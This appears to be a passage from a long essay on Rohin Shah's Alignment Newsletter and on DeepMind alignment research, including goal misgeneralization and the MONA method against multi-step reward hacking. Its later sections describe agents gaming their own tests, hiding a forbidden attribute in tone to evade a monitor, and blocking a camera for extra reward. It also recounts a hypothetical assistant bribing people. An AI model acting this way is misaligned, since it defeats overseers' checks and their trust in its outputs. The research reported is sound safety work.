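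The 90% estimate is weaker support for the rule than it seems. Authors often know things about their work that they left out of the paper, but they are also the most motivated to defend it. It is also hard to stay critical of someone in a friendly conversation, so Shah's opinion of a paper could become more favorable without becoming more accurate.

He recognised that the rule had drawbacks. Because he wasn't saying everything he believed, he was more likely to give readers a false impression. Disagreement also helps research advance, but he thought it could do so in private messages, in conversation or on the Alignment Forum. One reader told him that the rule was sensible but made it feel less urgent to correct him. This may help explain why hardly anyone commented on the newsletter, which puzzled Shah.

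The rule also conflicted with Shah's reason for writing opinions. He said they were probably the newsletter's key feature, because authors tend to be too positive about their own work and readers need an outsider's judgement. An outsider who holds back negative judgements only partly corrects for that. Readers also couldn't safely treat a missing opinion as disapproval, since Shah often left one out for papers he had chosen as highlights.

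The newsletter did include milder criticism. In #166 a contributor named Zach reviewed a set of tests for learning from human preferences, designed by Dragan and others at Berkeley, and doubted that it was "a large step forward". In #168 Shah welcomed Open Philanthropy's plan to fund better measurements of AI risk. But he said good results wouldn't give him high confidence in a system's safety, because an AI with the wrong goal could perform well on every test until it was able to act on that goal.

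Shah kept his harsher remarks for the private CHAI edition. CHAI's members could learn which papers he thought were bad and why, while DeepMind's researchers, including any whose work he had criticised, saw only the milder public edition. Shah described the private edition in April 2019, but he doesn't seem to have said publicly how often it differed from the public one or whether it continued after he left Berkeley.

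### The conflict of interest

In April 2019, well over a year before Shah joined DeepMind, a reader suggested that a small independent organisation should publish the newsletter, so that subscribers would worry less about getting the "spin" of DeepMind or some other host. Shah answered that setting up an organisation would be costly and bring little benefit, but he didn't respond to the point about spin. By then he already knew several people at both DeepMind and OpenAI.

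He had another conflict of interest from the start, because he covered his own research. In 2019 he said he was worried that his posts didn't get a fresh perspective in the newsletter, but he saw no easy solution. Contributors also covered their own work. Dan Hendrycks wrote both the summary and the opinion for the highlight of #167, a paper on unsolved safety problems that he had co-written. He disclosed this, but readers didn't get an outsider's view of the paper.

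DeepMind's work was already prominent before Shah moved there. In late 2019 and early 2020, the company's program for Atari and Go featured in the title of #75, and recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike was then working on at DeepMind, was the subject of #79. The main items in the last eight issues, all from after the move, show no general takeover by his employer:

| Issue | Main item | Source |
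|---|---|---|
| #166 | Why this may be the most important century | Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy |
| #167 | Unsolved problems in machine-learning safety | Researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI |
| #168 | Four requests for grant proposals | Open Philanthropy |
| #169 | Cooperation with people in *Overcooked* | DeepMind |
| #170 | The risk from power-seeking AI | Carlsmith, Open Philanthropy |
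| #171 | Debate on the difficulty of alignment | Yudkowsky of MIRI, and Ngo |
| #172 | No research items | None |
| #173 | Gopher and Chinchilla | DeepMind |

Open Philanthropy, which had paid to start CHAI, supplied the main item more often than DeepMind did. But eight issues are a small sample, and counting main items can't show which papers Shah would have chosen if he had worked elsewhere.

Shah's opinions are even harder to use as evidence of bias. He was rarely harsh about anyone in public, so his gentle treatment of DeepMind's papers could reflect either loyalty or his usual manners. The *Overcooked* item is more informative because he had interests on both sides. He worked for DeepMind, but the Berkeley method that its paper outperformed came from a 2019 paper he had co-written with Dragan and others. He reported plainly that the Berkeley method had done worse, then gave a reason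 why it might still do better in theory. He didn't mention either connection in the item, though elsewhere in the same issue he referred to another of his papers as his own.

The case for bias is strongest in #173. Shah had half a year of research to choose from after the break, and he filled almost the whole issue with DeepMind's work. Neither of the last two issues summarised OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, on training language models with human feedback to follow instructions, though it had come out during the break and was closer to the newsletter's usual subject than Gopher was. But Shah may have started with the papers he knew best, and he apparently expected to write more issues.

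The same issue advertised a job on DeepMind's long-term strategy and governance team, and My Podcast Data's copy has an extra line about openings on the Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams. Shah led the Alignment team, so he was now using the newsletter to recruit for his own team, though the notice didn't mention his role. The same list included jobs at Anthropic and several nonprofits, and the newsletter had advertised other employers' vacancies before.

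## Who read the newsletter and what effect it had

The newsletter had far more subscribers than there were alignment researchers. In April 2019 it had 889, and Shah thought only 100 to 200 of them could be technical safety researchers or people working on AI strategy and policy. By April 2021 it had 2,443. He never found out who most of the others were or what they got from it.

### Subscribers, opens and clicks

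The *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* lists the seven weeks in which more than 25 people signed up, which together brought in 520 of the first year's 887 new subscribers. The original announcement brought in 139 people in a week. In July 2018 the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage tweeted about his favourite newsletters, and 112 more joined. Shah could not remember the cause of another jump of 77. Outside those weeks the list grew by about eight people a week. Over the next two years it grew by about 15 a week, although Shah did nothing to publicise it.

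The last published figure, "over 2600", is less reliable. It comes from a wiki page on the EA Forum, which dates it to May 2022. An editor entered the number in December 2021, replacing a figure cited to Shah, and gave no source. The same editor later changed the date to March 2022 and then to May without changing the number, so it is safer to treat it as a rough figure for the end of 2021.

Shah also published the share of subscribers who opened a typical issue and the share who clicked on a link in it. Multiplying these by the number of subscribers gives the approximate number of people:

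| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Share who opened an issue | Just over 50% | 39% |
| People who opened it | About 450 | About 950 |
| Share who clicked on a link | 10–15% | 4% |
| People who clicked | 89–133 | 98 |
| Clickers per 100 openers | 20–30 | 10 |

Twice as many people were opening the newsletter in 2021, but the number clicking through to the papers had not grown. People may have been reading the newsletter instead of the papers, as Shah suggested, because his summaries now explained more. He also pointed out that he was covering fewer items, so each issue had fewer links that might interest a reader. Later subscribers may also have been less keen than those who signed up in the first weeks. Click counts for each link would help distinguish these explanations, but Shah published only averages.

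Open rates are a crude measure of readership. Early in the pandemic, the newsletter's open rate alternated between less than 20% and more than 40%, never falling in between, and Shah had no idea why. He pointed out that someone who opens an email may close it at once. But the figures also leave out everyone who read the newsletter on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or Twitter, or listened to the podcast.

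### The subscribers Shah looked up

In 2019 Shah picked 25 subscribers at random and tried to find out who they were. He had met eight of them and heard of two more.

| Shah's description | Number of the 25 |
|---|---|
| Researcher with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk | 6 |
| Could not easily be found | 5 |
| Member of the existential-risk community | 4 |
| Student | 3 |
| Interested in AI and existential risk | 3 |
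| AI researcher sympathetic to concerns about existential risk | 2 |
| Involved with an AI startup | 2 |

If the whole list had the same make-up as the sample of 25, about 142 of the 889 subscribers would have belonged to the existential-risk community, near the middle of Shah's range of 100 to 200. But with such a small sample, the true number could be anywhere from about 60 to 310 (a 95% confidence interval), and not everyone in that community does research. Shah also assigned the categories by himself, judging quickly from what he could find online. He sampled the whole list, including the half who didn't open a typical issue, and he doesn't seem to have repeated this after the list grew.

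Shah found it very hard to tell why the people he didn't know had subscribed. He wrote mainly for technical safety researchers and left much of their jargon unexplained, so he had expected outsiders to struggle. He thought they might understand more than he assumed, or at least get the gist. He also guessed that they might be using the newsletter only as a list of links, have an illusion of understanding it, or enjoy feeling part of an elite that knew the jargon. A second-year college student replied that the last of these "might be me at this point".

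Another reader tried to explain the number of subscribers with a rough calculation. About 2,500 people a year answered a survey of the effective altruism movement. The reader guessed that they made up between 10% and 70% of the movement, and so estimated its size at about 10,000 people. About 16% of respondents considered AI risk a top priority. If half of those were thinking of a career in the field, that would be roughly 1,000 people, close to the number of subscribers. Shah found this roughly plausible, although from experience he would have guessed that only 100 to 200 people were trying to enter the field. The close match is partly luck, because the reader's range for the size of the movement allows any answer from about 290 to 2,000.

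Shah didn't report where subscribers worked, so these figures don't show how many people at DeepMind read the newsletter. He believed that nearly everyone in the field read it. He was also 95% confident that no company's safety team kept a comparable database, so DeepMind's researchers probably had nothing similar in-house, which would have given them a reason to subscribe.

### Keeping researchers up to date

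Shah thought the newsletter's most important benefit was telling technical researchers about work outside their own subfields, but this was also the benefit he was least sure of. Apart from one colleague at CHAI, he heard from someone about the content only once every three or four weeks. He thought it entirely possible that the newsletter didn't broaden anyone's reading at all, and said it wasn't worth his time if it only improved reputations.

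The readers who answered Shah's retrospective were more positive. One didn't know how else they would find all the relevant new papers and posts. Another found both the summaries and the opinions extremely helpful for keeping up. But several were laymen who read the newsletter now and then to follow general trends. One of them wondered whether the serious readers were all on the email list and the casual ones on LessWrong. Shah replied that many email subscribers only skimmed it too.

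In April 2021 he asked readers to rate the newsletter on a five-point scale that ran from "Useless" to "This is amazing!". He converted the answers to numbers from 1 to 5:

| Part of the newsletter | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The newsletter overall | 4.47 |
| Regular summaries | 4.27 |
| Highlights | 4.02 |
| Opinions | 3.95 |
| Source of interesting things to read | 3.91 |
| Long summaries that filled a whole issue | 3.88 |

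When he asked readers what they valued about the newsletter, by far the most common answer was that it helped them keep up with the field, especially with work that hadn't appeared on the Alignment Forum. Respondents also rated the summaries above the newsletter's usefulness for finding things to read, which is some evidence that many people read it instead of the papers.

The survey drew only 66 responses, at least one of them a duplicate, from a list of more than 2,400. People who dislike a newsletter are unlikely to fill in its survey, and three of the five possible answers were favourable. Judging by the names given, alignment researchers were over-represented among respondents. The survey does at least show that unprompted praise can be misleading. Readers had often told Shah that they especially liked the long summaries, but these came last in the survey.

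A survey from June and July 2022 is more useful because Shah didn't run it and it covered 24 resources, including books, podcasts, courses and talks. The host of an alignment podcast designed it to find out how useful people found his show, and had others promote it so that his involvement wouldn't affect the answers. People rated each resource they had spent more than 30 minutes on, from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful).

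People paid to do technical alignment research gave the newsletter an average rating of 3.2, the second highest of all, but very few of them rated it. The survey also reported "total usefulness", the average multiplied by the number of people who gave a rating. The newsletter's total was at most 19, and 19 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 6, so no more than six of the 30 paid researchers rated it. Among the 51 people who spent at least some of their time on technical alignment problems, the same calculation gives about 16 raters (42 ÷ 2.6). One comment on the results pointed out that this is low for a newsletter whose main purpose was to keep such people informed.

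The true shares may be somewhat higher. Only 99 of the 139 people who described their background left usable ratings, partly because a fault in the survey ruined some answers. The newsletter had also published nothing since January. But issue #172 advertised what appears to be the same survey, which should have brought in more of the newsletter's readers. Shah believed in 2019 that nearly everyone in the field read it, but that was probably not true by 2022 and may never have been. Paid researchers got more total usefulness from conversations with other researchers at conferences (28) and from talks (26).

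### Newcomers without a mentor

Shah also hoped the newsletter would help people new to AI safety build their knowledge without a mentor. He hadn't expected this to matter much when he started, but by 2019 he was less sure of that.

The 2022 survey suggests that the newsletter did matter to people trying to move into a technical alignment career. Among the 68 respondents in this group, it had the second-highest total usefulness of any resource, 76, behind only the 80,000 Hours podcast. Its average rating in the group was no higher than about 2.7, so at least 28 people, or 41% of the group, must have rated it. That is twice the share among paid researchers. The groups overlap and the numbers are small, but a newsletter written for working researchers may have reached a larger share of the people hoping to join them.

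Newcomers are also the most likely to have taken their picture of the field from Shah. The college student who joked about belonging to an elite looked up whatever they didn't understand in his summaries, and had begun to build a knowledge base that way. The student hoped for a career in computing ethics and wasn't sure they would end up in AI safety. Another reader followed only part of each issue but planned to go back through the archive if they took up the subject seriously in a few years.

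These accounts describe people learning about the field, not joining it. It is hard to find working researchers who say the newsletter brought them in, even though at least 28 people trying to enter the field in 2022 had used it. Newcomers could also get Shah's views elsewhere. One person who had spent several confusing months trying to get into alignment particularly liked a literature review by Shah and an interview with him. Someone like that might well come to share Shah's outlook without learning it from the newsletter.

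In the 2022 survey, people who worked professionally on alignment were more likely to recommend the newsletter to their colleagues than to newcomers. For newcomers, they preferred other resources, including an introductory course and Robert Miles's videos.

### Reputation

Shah was fairly confident that the newsletter had improved some reputations. He hadn't expected this because he hadn't thought it would become so large. He hoped careful writing about current AI would show the wider research community that safety researchers weren't outsiders criticising a subject they didn't understand. He also wanted people to have good reason to listen to him and to CHAI in future.

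The newsletter's best-documented effect is on Shah's own reputation. In 2019 he said he was best known for the newsletter. The introduction to a conference talk he gave in the sixth year of his doctorate described him the same way and called the newsletter popular. He was therefore well known among alignment researchers before DeepMind hired him. His reputation may have helped him get the job, but he also had a relevant thesis, and nothing public shows how DeepMind weighed the two.

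CHAI clearly thought the newsletter reflected well on it. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes One Year Retrospective on the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) directed visitors to Shah's review within ten days, even though he had written in it that the newsletter might not be worth the effort. That September, CHAI noted that the newsletter had been "incubated at CHAI". These notices show that CHAI wanted credit for the newsletter, but they don't show that the newsletter improved its reputation.

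There is even less evidence about the wider AI community. The best evidence that the newsletter reached people who weren't already sympathetic is that six researchers in Shah's sample had no obvious interest in existential risk. If the sample was representative, about 210 of the 889 subscribers were like them. But Shah couldn't tell why the six had subscribed, and people sometimes subscribe to newsletters they don't respect.

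### Information cascades

Shah thought the only possible harm important enough to consider was an information cascade, in which a belief spreads because people copy one another without checking it for themselves. If nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, they might all pick up the same belief from it and then become too confident because everyone else seemed to agree.

Suppose that Shah supports some claim in the newsletter and that he is right about such claims 70% of the time. (The numbers here are invented.) A researcher with no previous opinion should now think the claim is 70% likely to be true, which is odds of 7 to 3. She then learns that four colleagues believe it too. If each of them had investigated it separately, with the same 70% reliability, each would multiply the odds by 7/3:

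(7/3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1, or about 99%

But if all four got the claim from the newsletter, their agreement tells her nothing new, and the correct figure is still 70%.

The error also makes the belief hard to correct. Suppose she looks into the claim herself, again with 70% reliability, and concludes it is false. Her confidence should fall from 70% to 50%. If she has mistaken her colleagues for independent witnesses, it falls only from 99% to 97%. She will probably assume she made a mistake and tell no one. Others who find the same problem will do likewise, so in the 30% of cases where Shah is wrong, the whole group may stay wrong.

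In 2019 Shah was not too worried about the newsletter's influence on what researchers believed. It covered so much that some readers would always forget any given idea, so he doubted that a single idea could spread widely through it. He thought only big ideas that he repeated often could cause trouble. The most obvious was his opposition to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view of AI risk, but their view still seemed quite common among researchers after a year of issues. He would also have been really surprised if existing researchers had adopted a big idea only because others believed it, though he accepted that they might give other people's opinions too much weight.

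The first of these reasons became weaker as the newsletter changed. By 2021 Shah was covering fewer articles and choosing them partly to fit his own views, so his main ideas came up more often and had less competition. The survival of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view is also weak evidence, because it might have been more common still without the newsletter. Shah's last reason applies only to established researchers. Newcomers, who seem to have been a large part of his audience, had fewer opinions of their own to set against his.

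One reader thought the risk of cascades was very low because Shah kept his opinions visibly separate from what a paper's authors thought, which discourages uncritical agreement. The reader also expected people in this field to be unusually alert to cascades, and added that it would be a bad sign if nothing in the newsletter ever became widely accepted, because either the field would be making no progress or the newsletter would be missing its best ideas. Shah answered that he was worried about the cases where he was wrong. He said people often accept what journalists write without question, and researchers reading about someone else's subfield might treat him the same way. He agreed that the field's alertness to cascades helped a lot and was the main reason he wasn't too worried, but he wasn't confident that it was enough.

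His later account of how he wrote the summaries suggests that his opinions were less separate from them than the reader thought. In May 2021 he explained that a summary contained things the authors would agree with, but that he usually left out claims he thought were wrong unless they were central to the article. Readers who skipped his opinion to avoid his influence therefore still got a version of the paper that he had edited. Authors often had a chance to comment on a draft and were usually happy with it, which protected them from being misrepresented but didn't tell readers what had been left out.

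As a remedy, the same reader suggested that two or more contributors publish different opinions of the same paper. This would probably have worked well in the example above, since readers would have seen immediately that informed people disagreed. But the newsletter increasingly depended on Shah as most of its other writers stopped contributing.

Issue #80, on why AI risk might be solved without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future, was a likely place for a cascade to start. It summarised AI Impacts' conversations with Shah, Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson, and Adam Gleave, who, like Shah, was a doctoral student at CHAI. Shah noted three points on which the four broadly agreed, including that the traditional arguments for AI risk were relatively unconvincing. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it might seem, because the issue was about researchers who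 were optimistic, which made some agreement inevitable, and because Shah and Gleave worked in the same research centre.

Some readers objected to it. One argued that machine-learning researchers tend to try random fixes until something appears to work, which is a reason to doubt that they will correct the deeper faults. Another complained that the title implied people should care less about AI risk, even though a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe called for many more resources. Several disputed Christiano's argument that few things can each destroy a tenth of the future's value, because otherwise there would be no expected value left. They replied that this might be a good reason to act as if the world is fairly safe, but not to believe that it is.

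This was an exception, though. Just under half of the 173 issues in Shah's index have no comments on LessWrong. The share was about two-thirds in the first year and about 40% afterwards. People who write comments are also the least likely to be caught in a cascade. Those most at risk quickly read a summary in a subfield they don't know, and they leave almost no record of having read it.

### What would show an effect on beliefs

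Subscribers may have agreed with Shah before they read him, and may have subscribed for that reason. Shah recognized that if nobody objected to what he wrote, he might be right, or he might only be telling people what they already believed and so achieving little. His best guess was that he told readers things they hadn't known but accepted once they heard them. Even then, he suspected they weren't learning much.

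A direct test would be to survey people about their beliefs before they subscribed and again a year later, and compare them with similar people who hadn't subscribed. An easier test would be to use the database to check whether alignment researchers cited highlighted papers sooner than comparable papers that Shah had left out. But Shah chose papers he thought were useful, and researchers might have cited those more anyway. The break from January to July 2022 could help with this, because he missed papers then for reasons unrelated to their quality.

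Copied mistakes would be the clearest sign that a writer had relied on the newsletter. In issue #173, Shah mistakenly called language models "overtrained". Anyone who repeated this when writing about the Chinchilla paper would very probably have got it from him, not from the paper. Distinctive wording could also be a sign, but a weaker one, since two people can easily choose the same phrase.

Nobody seems to have published a study of any of these kinds. A study of DeepMind would also have to concentrate on the period before Shah arrived, from April 2018 to about the end of 2020. After that, his colleagues could hear his opinions at work, and he was soon managing some of them, so nobody could confidently attribute a change in their views to the newsletter.

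## What the combined group has worked on

Two papers Shah wrote with DeepMind colleagues are better evidence of what he brought from Berkeley than his newsletter's readership is. The first, from 2022, is about systems that learn the wrong goal from correct feedback. The second, from 2025, is about training agents to have no reason to cheat over several steps. Neither is about assistance games, although the 2022 paper borrows an idea from them.

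### Goal misgeneralization

The boat in the racing game failed because its designers rewarded the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure that can happen even when the reward is correct.

Their main example is an agent in a simulated 3D world that has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. It gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training it often shared the world with an expert bot that knew the order, so it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed that one too, although it could see its own rewards, and collected so many penalties that it scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

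The agent could still find its way around obstacles and keep up with its partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck in one place, an ordinary breakdown that does less damage. Nobody had built the agent to fail like this. It came from the "learning by watching" project that Shah had summarised in issue #173. Ed Hughes, one of the agent's developers, told Shah and his co-authors about the problem.

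The definition starts from the fact that a neural network's parameters can take many different values that score equally well in training but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Shah and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization if three things are true in the new situation:

- The system has the abilities it needs for the intended goal, so a little extra tuning would make it pursue that goal.
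- Its behaviour doesn't fit the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does fit some other goal, meaning that it performs a different task well.

A "goal" here only describes the system's behaviour. The system doesn't have to want anything or contain a representation of the goal.

In another example, the failure appears without any reinforcement learning taking place. The researchers showed DeepMind's language model Gopher ten worked examples in which a computer asks the user for the values of exactly two unknowns, then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But given 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user replied. It behaved as if its goal was to ask at least one question before answering.

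That mistake is harmless, but the same reasoning applies to a very capable system that has the wrong goal and knows that people will shut it down if it misbehaves. Such a system would act just like a well-behaved one in training, so both would get the same scores. Shah and colleagues illustrated the danger with a story about a programming assistant that wants people to click "merge" on its code, and eventually steals billions of dollars to bribe them. They thought the details quite implausible, but knew of no technical reason why something like it couldn't happen.

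Their examples are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because they designed many of them to show it. One of the two they found in existing systems is also doubtful. OpenAI's InstructGPT gave detailed advice on shoplifting, possibly because it had learned to be informative when its developers also wanted it to be harmless. But OpenAI had told its human raters to put helpfulness first during training, so the raters may have preferred such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault.

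### How much of it came from Berkeley

All seven authors worked at DeepMind, and Shah is the only one known to have come from CHAI. Krakovna had been on the team since 2016. She, Jonathan Uesato, Ramana Kumar and Zac Kenton had also helped write DeepMind's 2020 article on "specification gaming", its name for failures like the boat's. More than half of the authors had therefore already published together on unintended goals before Shah arrived. (Rahtz, the former CHAI intern, was another author of the 2020 article, which suggests that he reached DeepMind before Shah did.)

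The idea also had several earlier sources. In 2018 Christiano distinguished harmless from harmful failures of generalization. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and others described a special case, in which a trained system itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. Lauro Langosco, David Krueger and others then demonstrated goal misgeneralization in video games. In one game, an agent had always found a coin at the far end of the level, and it kept running there after the researchers moved the coin.

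Berkeley's influence is clearest in one of the remedies Shah and colleagues suggested, in which a system keeps every hypothesis that fits its training data and asks a person whenever those hypotheses disagree. This is close to the logic of the off-switch game, and they cited the original paper on assistance games and a later one by several of the same researchers. But they gave the remedy only one paragraph, alongside several others, and didn't test it. They warned that a system that acts only when all its hypotheses agree may be too cautious to be useful, and that one that averages them depends heavily on its starting beliefs.

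A toy example in the appendix is even closer to Shah's old subject, and it shows reward learning going wrong. An assistant infers Alice's preferences from flights she has booked, assigning weights to cost, number of stops and whether the flight leaves at night. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. She once chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 units over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. Her true weights score these flights −10, −12 and −13, so her choice ranks first. But the weights 1, −5 and 2 score them 9, 1 and 3, which also ranks her choice first. An assistant that settles on the second set will book her expensive night flights, and nothing in her past choices shows that it is wrong.

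### What researchers have found since

More varied training often fixes the problem. Shah and colleagues repeated the coin experiment and found that an agent trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in testing. It is much harder to know in advance which kinds of variety a system will need.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tried to find the useful variety automatically. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. If it is elsewhere in only 1% of mazes, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 1% of the available reward, so ordinary training has little reason to correct it. They therefore measured the mouse's regret in each maze:

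regret = best achievable reward − reward the mouse actually gets

A second program searches for mazes where regret is high and trains the mouse on them. If the mouse ignores the cheese, these are the mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. The researchers proved that if training brings the worst-case regret within a small amount ε of its minimum, the mouse's average reward will be within ε of the best possible in any mixture of the mazes. The proof assumes that the designers can create the revealing mazes and reward the mouse correctly in them.

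In the experiments, ordinary training needed about 10% of the mazes to have the cheese elsewhere before the mouse reliably learned to look for it. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. They were less reliable in a harder game with keys and chests, where one of them did worse than ordinary training because it misjudged the best achievable score.

The 2025 paper applies a Berkeley method to a problem that DeepMind researchers had helped to define. Dennis had developed the method, a way of choosing training environments, in 2020 with Russell and others, and he was at Google DeepMind when he co-wrote the paper. Karim Abdel Sadek, its joint first author, was at Berkeley, and the acknowledgements thank Shah for feedback. But the other authors were at Oxford, Cambridge, University College London and Montreal, and the method is unrelated to assistance games.

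Researchers have also built the failure into language models on purpose. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, trained a small model to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. They then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, using only questions labelled A. Its accuracy on these rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero, because it had learned to always answer as Alice. This shows that better performance in training can come with much worse performance elsewhere, even when the task is identical. The experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in models that weren't designed to fail this way.

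The term is now in general use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the 2022 paper, and *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) connects it with the finding that training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general.

### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy of at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an agent can use an early step to weaken the checks on a later one. The paper's method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is for cases where overseers can't recognise the cheating when they see it.

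At each step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that maximises the reward now plus the rewards expected later:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

Here s is the state of the world, E the expected value and γ the discount factor. A high reward at the end therefore reinforces every step that led to it, including one that disabled a check. MONA drops the later rewards and puts an overseer's opinion in their place:

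rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future. Training then goes as follows:

1. The agent takes a step.
2. The overseer judges the step and its likely usefulness, without seeing what happens next.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's choice of that step using only this judgement.
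4. The agent takes its next step, and nothing it earns there counts towards the earlier one.

The agent can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer can see why each step makes sense. Suppose a programming agent first writes tests and then writes code that has to pass them. (These numbers are invented.)

| Tests the agent writes | Immediate reward | Approval | Later reward for the code | Ordinary total | MONA total |
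|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Thorough | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests even when it includes the overseer's approval, because they make the second step easy. MONA favours thorough ones.

#### The three experiments

The first experiment used this programming task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for each problem, and another copy of the model rated whether they were correct but not whether they covered the problem properly. The first copy then wrote code and earned a reward for passing its own tests. The researchers told it to be a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise too good at such problems to improve. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating consistently. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and submitted code that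 returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher than that and hardly ever triggered the monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. It had learned to use a more negative tone for English applicants, who were always rejected in the data. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score collapsed.

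The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. MONA lost real accuracy here, all of it from information the agent wasn't supposed to use. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it in the tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. If so, a model may conceal its reasoning even when nobody has penalised it for being open.

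In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both for a double reward. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this, but the MONA agent didn't. With accurate approval, the MONA agent did the job properly, but it failed more often as the researchers made the approval less accurate. Letting it plan a few steps ahead helped, but letting it plan further brought the cheating back.

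In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) extracted exact figures for a neural-network version of the grid experiment from data the DeepMind researchers had released. Agents cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training but never after MONA, which produced the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases. This confirms the published result but isn't an independent replication. Heath also replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn what to approve of. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may simply have needed more training.

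#### Limits and costs

MONA fails if the approval depends on actual outcomes. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decision a fixed copy of the model would make, the agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summary. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The programming agent could, for instance, write code that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers. Developers have to choose steps small enough to judge, and Farquhar and colleagues admit that this may be difficult with very capable systems.

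The more general drawback of MONA is that an agent won't learn good strategies its overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have found AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol. MONA can still do better than imitation. They proved that if approval reflects how well an expert would do from each new position, the agent does at least as well as that expert. They don't recommend the method for present systems, where developers can usually notice and correct cheating.

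#### Its debt to Berkeley

Only two of the seven authors, Lindner and Shah, are known to have been at CHAI. Christiano proposed training agents on approval in 2014, and the camera puzzle comes from Armstrong in Oxford. The researchers used a theorem by Everitt, Ortega, Legg and others at DeepMind to show that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. Carey, who had criticised the assistance game in 2017, also worked on the theorem. The paper cites three works that Dragan co-wrote but none on assistance games. Emmons gave detailed comments and suggested improvements to the theory, and Dennis and Dragan also commented on drafts.

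Like the off-switch game, MONA uses a person's judgement to stop a plan that the machine would otherwise carry out. But in an assistance game the human and the robot both have to look ahead, because the human gives up a little on the first move so that the robot can do better on the second. MONA instead makes the agent safer by stopping it from looking ahead. The agent also doesn't need any belief about what the overseer wants, and only has to take steps that the overseer approves of.

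Emmons, Jenner and Shah also wrote together on monitoring models' written reasoning.

### The two research programmes

The team's wider programme has moved even further from assistance games. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which Shah and Farquhar still recommend as the best guide to the team's thinking, sets out two defences against misalignment. The first is to train a model well, through better oversight and more robust training. The second is to limit the harm a misaligned model can do, by monitoring it and controlling what it can access. Uncertainty was the foundation of the off-switch game, but here estimating a model's uncertainty is only one of the techniques that could strengthen these defences.

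In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar listed the team's recent work under headings that include interpretability, amplified oversight, causal alignment and the alignment of Gemini. None of the work they describe uses assistance games, and the list has no heading for them.

Amplified oversight, which includes MONA, aims to help weaker overseers give good feedback to stronger systems. Most of this work is on debate, in which one AI tries to expose flaws in another's argument to a judge. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into so many hard ones that its opponent can't tell which contains the mistake. The team proposed letting the opponent give a probability for each claim instead of finding the mistake. The dishonest debater then has to say which probability is wrong, but it can't, because its own argument is too confusing.

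The DeepMind researchers have also studied how to reduce errors by human raters. AI-generated evidence helped raters check facts, but when they also saw the AI's reasoning and confidence, they trusted it too much and became less accurate. Human error also matters in the off-switch game, where it reduces a robot's incentive to defer.

The causal work has the most in common with CHAI's. Shah and Farquhar report a proof that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of the world, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's behaviour without assuming the agent is highly rational. CHAI's researchers had long worked on a similar problem, getting machines to infer people's goals from imperfect behaviour, whereas the causal group wants to help people learn about machines.

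This comparison exaggerates the contrast because it sets one team's description of itself against the best-known theory of a whole research centre. CHAI's students also worked on interpretability and monitoring, and much of DeepMind's recent work on debate is unpublished.

### From research to implementation

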